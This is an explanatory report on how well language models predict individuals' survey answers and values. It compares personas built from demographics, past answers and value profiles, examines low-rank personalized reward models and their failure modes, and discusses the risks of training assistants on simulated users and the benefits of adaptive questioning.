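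Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, had three recent models predict the answers of people in a Dutch survey panel. Accuracy was similar across genders, age groups and types of household, but much lower for people with unusual patterns of answers. Checking accuracy by age or gender may therefore not reveal this gap. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because any predictor does worse on unusual people.

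### Do earlier answers predict better than demographics?

Models usually predict a person's answers better from that person's earlier answers than from demographic facts alone. Hwang, Majumder and Tandon showed this early on in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (2023), using a version of GPT-3 and Pew Research Center surveys. For each person, they treated a fifth of the answers on a topic as past opinions and had the model predict the rest.

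In *Aplaud*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with GPT-5 on four Pew surveys and the General Social Survey. They gave the model either a profile of each person alone or the profile plus the person's five past answers most relevant to the question. The table shows the share of answers that the models predicted exactly in these two studies and in the Dutch one.

| Model and survey | Background facts | Background facts and relevant past answers |
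|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, Pew surveys | 47% | 54% |
| GPT-5, average of five US surveys | 52% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4, Dutch panel | 51% | 53% |

The relevance of the answers matters more than their number. In Hwang and colleagues' study, GPT-3 scored 51% when given up to 16 of a person's past opinions on the topic, and 54% when given only the eight most relevant. The Dutch gain was probably smaller because the past answers came from different questionnaires, often about other subjects.

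Past answers may also help a model reproduce the links between opinions. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) simulated Europeans' attitudes to retirement saving. Only the simulations based on other survey answers reproduced how three factors interact, while those based only on demographics drifted toward the average. According to *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (2026), personas built from values and identity alone can match or beat those that also include demographics, with much less demographic bias.

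However, 60% accuracy is weak evidence that a model can infer an individual's values, because most people give the same answer to some questions. Li, Jin and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Mistral 7B, on everyone's answers together, without adjusting it to each person. Its accuracy averaged 56% to 60%, depending on the training method.

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) subtracted each question's average answer to separate knowledge of the person from knowledge of the question. They then measured how much of the remaining variation between people the predictions explained. The table shows the results for Peng and colleagues' digital twins, which answered questions on subjects far from most of the information in their profiles.

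| Prediction based on | Variation between people explained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no information about the person | 0.1% |
| GPT-4.1, demographics | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1, detailed records from earlier surveys | 4.4% |
| Regression using those records and other people's answers to the question | 9.0% |

The detailed records explained twice as much as demographics did, but both explained very little. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues studied, language models were less accurate than a program that gave everyone the average human answer.

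Misjudging the average is part of the reason, but the models' predictions also seem to vary too much from person to person. The error formula applies to any set of predictions, with *r* as their correlation with the real answers and *s* as their spread relative to those answers. With errors in the averages removed, GPT-4.1's predictions correlated with people's answers at about 0.24 and had a typical spread of 0.63. This gives an error of roughly 1.1, so the predictions would still be worse than predicting the average for everyone. Shrinking the predicted differences between people to a spread of 0.24 would lower the error to 0.94.

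In another dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation between them was stable, so people's opinions aren't mostly noise, either. Of that 61%, 6 percentage points came from people's general tendency to give higher or lower answers, and 55 came from lasting opinions about particular questions. The language model recovered only about a tenth of those 55 points. It did far better on ten questions about support for policies and recovered almost nothing on other subjects.

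This fits the evidence on constraint. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* found that models predicted more than 60% of answers on subjects tied closely to party, such as which party is most competent, and did worse where Converse's theory implies weaker links. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) found that a model's predictions did not help tell individuals apart on 40 of 133 questions from a US election survey. For most opinions, a system has to ask a person about the subject to find out what they think.

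### Describing someone's values in plain language

A system can also describe a person's inferred values in words. In Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues' *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), one language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short description of the values behind them. A second model uses only this description to predict the person's other ratings.

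The researchers compared these value profiles with demographics and with the original ratings on four large datasets, covering political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot replies and moral judgments. They measured how much each improved the predicted probabilities of people's real answers. The original ratings helped most, and the best profiles preserved over 70% of that benefit. Profiles also helped more than demographics wherever both were available, except on political opinions, where party affiliation was a strong predictor.

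The main advantage of a profile over a list of hidden numbers is that people can read and correct it. Ruth could see that an assistant had described her as a religious conservative who opposes redistribution, and correct that description.

But a plausible profile may be wrong. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) has models infer what kind of person would prefer a given reply, and notes that many personas can explain the same preference. Someone who picks the shorter of two replies may be an expert, may be in a hurry, or may be tired of being lectured. We can't tell which from the choice alone, and each explanation implies different preferences on other questions.

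Sorensen and colleagues also tested how many profiles it takes to describe a population. They assigned each person to whichever of a few shared profiles best predicted their ratings. For political opinions and toxic replies, two profiles preserved more than half of the useful information, and eight worked about as well as giving each person their own. For hate speech and moral judgments, a few profiles preserved much less.

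### Reward models with a few shared dimensions

Developers often train assistants with a reward model, a program that gives each possible reply a score. They train it on people's choices between pairs of replies, using the Bradley-Terry formula:

probability of choosing reply A over reply B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

A standard reward model gives a reply the same score for everyone. A few choices aren't enough to learn a separate scoring rule for each user from scratch, so low-rank reward models assume that each person's preferences are a different weighting of the same few base scores. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) both use this approach.

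Suppose there are two base scores, which happen to measure thoroughness and caution. Reply A scores 2 for thoroughness and 0 for caution, and reply B scores 0 and 1.

| User's weights | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness 0.7, caution 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Thoroughness 0.2, caution 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 40% |

LoRe learns its base scores from users' choices, and nobody specifies what the scores measure. It starts with an existing reward model that turns each reply into 4,096 numbers. Training adjusts the formulas for the base scores and every user's weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a new user, LoRe keeps the base scores fixed and fits only the weights, which requires far less data.

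A model with fewer dimensions than people's preferences misses some of the variation in them. In the earlier example of opinions on taxes, housing and immigration, one dimension captures 50% of the variation in people's answers and two capture 80%. Collecting more choices from each user can't recover the missing variation, because no set of weights in the model can express it. Real values probably need many dimensions, since Suchecki and Florès found nearly ten in Europeans' answers to just 15 questions.

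A missing dimension can also distort the others. Suppose a user rejects a thorough reply because it mocks a religious custom, and no base score measures respect for religion. The fitting procedure may treat the rejection as a dislike of thoroughness, and the assistant will then start giving shorter replies.

One remedy is to add a correction for each person that isn't limited to the shared dimensions. Aplaud, a survey method from Li, Jin and colleagues, first trains a model on everyone's answers, then adjusts it for each person within the directions it has learned. It also adds a small personal correction that can point in any direction. This correction raised average accuracy on the five surveys by about 1.2 percentage points with both models in their main tests.

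*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports that a bug inflated LoRe's published results, which had seemed to show that a few dimensions are enough. Those results were that LoRe predicted 71% of new users' choices on PRISM, a dataset of choices by people from 75 countries, after seeing only about four choices from each user, compared with 61% for a single shared reward model. The software formatted rejected replies differently from chosen ones, so the model could identify the chosen reply by its punctuation. Fixing this reduced accuracy in the paper's replication from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe had started from.

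Eldagla and colleagues also built their own version, which splits each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. They tested it on PRISM and on 200 users of another dataset, Community Alignment, who typically made 225 choices each. Their version beat the original reward model by 3 percentage points on Community Alignment, but removing all the personal parts changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For new users, fitting a personal part to five choices made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared part alone. On PRISM, the personal parts gave no reliable benefit either.

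The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. When the researchers gave two groups of users in the PRISM data opposite artificial preferences, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The real data may still contain individual preferences that are weaker or that the 4,096 numbers don't represent well.

The same study shows how a small technical choice can exclude people with unusual tastes. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so with one base score it can't represent users who dislike what others like. On artificial users with conflicting tastes, it predicted 51% of choices correctly, about the same as chance. Allowing negative weights while still using one base score raised this to 89%.

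### Training on feedback from simulated users

Developers already get feedback from simulated users, which could supply an unlimited amount. For example, *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) uses interactions with simulated people to train an assistant that offers help unprompted, and mentions the privacy concerns and cost of studying real people.

Simulated users' preferences may be too similar to one another. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* (2026) used reviews by about 268,000 Amazon customers to represent each customer's preferences as a point in space. It then placed simulated customers in the same space, including some based on real customers' histories.

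| | Simulated customers based on real histories | Matched real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity within a group (1 means identical direction) | 0.94–0.99 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Coverage of real customers' preferences | 4.6–9.4% | — |
| Accuracy in ranking products | 0.72–0.85 | — |

Coverage is roughly the share of real customers who have a simulated customer close to them. More than 90% of real customers had no close match, even though the simulated customers ranked individual products fairly well. If the similarity figures are average cosines between pairs of customers, simulated customers within a group varied at most about a fifth as much as real customers did. Simulations based on real histories were much more realistic than those based on free-form personas, but still far from realistic enough.

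These are shopping preferences, and political or moral values could behave differently. But simulated people's political opinions also vary too little and are too strongly linked to one another, so an assistant trained on them could learn the same errors.

Suppose two values correlate at 0.2 among real people and 0.8 among simulated ones. An assistant trained on the simulated people would predict one value from the other using the 0.8 correlation. Its error would be 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, when tested on more simulated people, which looks good, but 1.32 with real users. More simulated feedback would only reinforce the wrong correlation.

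Simulated users can also make a method look better than it is if they are built to fit its assumptions. In one of LoRe's tests, the simulated users' tastes were weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models. LoRe predicted 94% to 96% of their choices, but these users had the kind of low-dimensional preferences that LoRe assumes.

If a developer only needs to guess what someone thinks, it may be better to have a model predict that person's views than role-play the person. Wedgwood and colleagues found that prediction worked better than role-play for GPT-5.4 and for two of the three other models they tested. Simulated users are still useful for finding software faults or for practicing conversations before a trial with real people.

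### When strong assumptions help

The best argument for assuming how values are linked is that an assistant would often know nothing about the links otherwise. It can't learn them from one new user, and estimates from a small group contain errors too. If a developer estimates a correlation of 0.2 from *n* people, chance adds about 0.96/*n* to the prediction error. With 20 people this is 0.048, more than the 0.04 that using the link could remove from that error. An assumed correlation that is wrong by 0.1 adds only 0.01, so the developer would need answers from about 96 people to estimate the link equally well.

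The assumed correlation therefore doesn't have to be exact. Any value above zero and below twice the true correlation predicts better than guessing the average. A developer who is unsure how strong a link is should assume a weaker one, because only an overestimate can do worse than ignoring the link.

Several weak links together can also be informative. Suppose a system knows *k* answers that each correlate at 0.2 with the target and with each other. At best, they explain this share of the variation in the target:

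share explained = 0.2²*k* / (1 + 0.2(*k* − 1))

If answers all correlate at 0.2 with one another and with a target answer, one answer explains 4% of the variance in the target, five explain 11% and twenty explain 17%. The share never exceeds 20%, however many answers are added. A single answer that correlates with the target at 0.6 explains 36%, so asking one closely related question is more informative than asking many loosely related ones.

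A system can choose which questions to ask as it goes along. *VISTA* (2026) represents a user's values as a range of possibilities, which it updates after each answer. It estimates how much each unasked question would reveal about the answers it needs to predict, then asks the most informative one. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal too little compared with the first. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) similarly favors questions that reveal the most about the structure connecting all of a user's preferences.

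These methods also depend on the assumed links. If a system assumes that religiosity nearly determines views on redistribution, then once it has recorded that Ruth is religious, asking her about redistribution will seem to add little. It may never ask, leaving the mistake undetected. One safeguard is to ask occasionally about something the system already predicts confidently, especially before acting on that prediction. If Ruth's answer differs from the prediction, the system should correct it and also rely less on its other assumptions about her.
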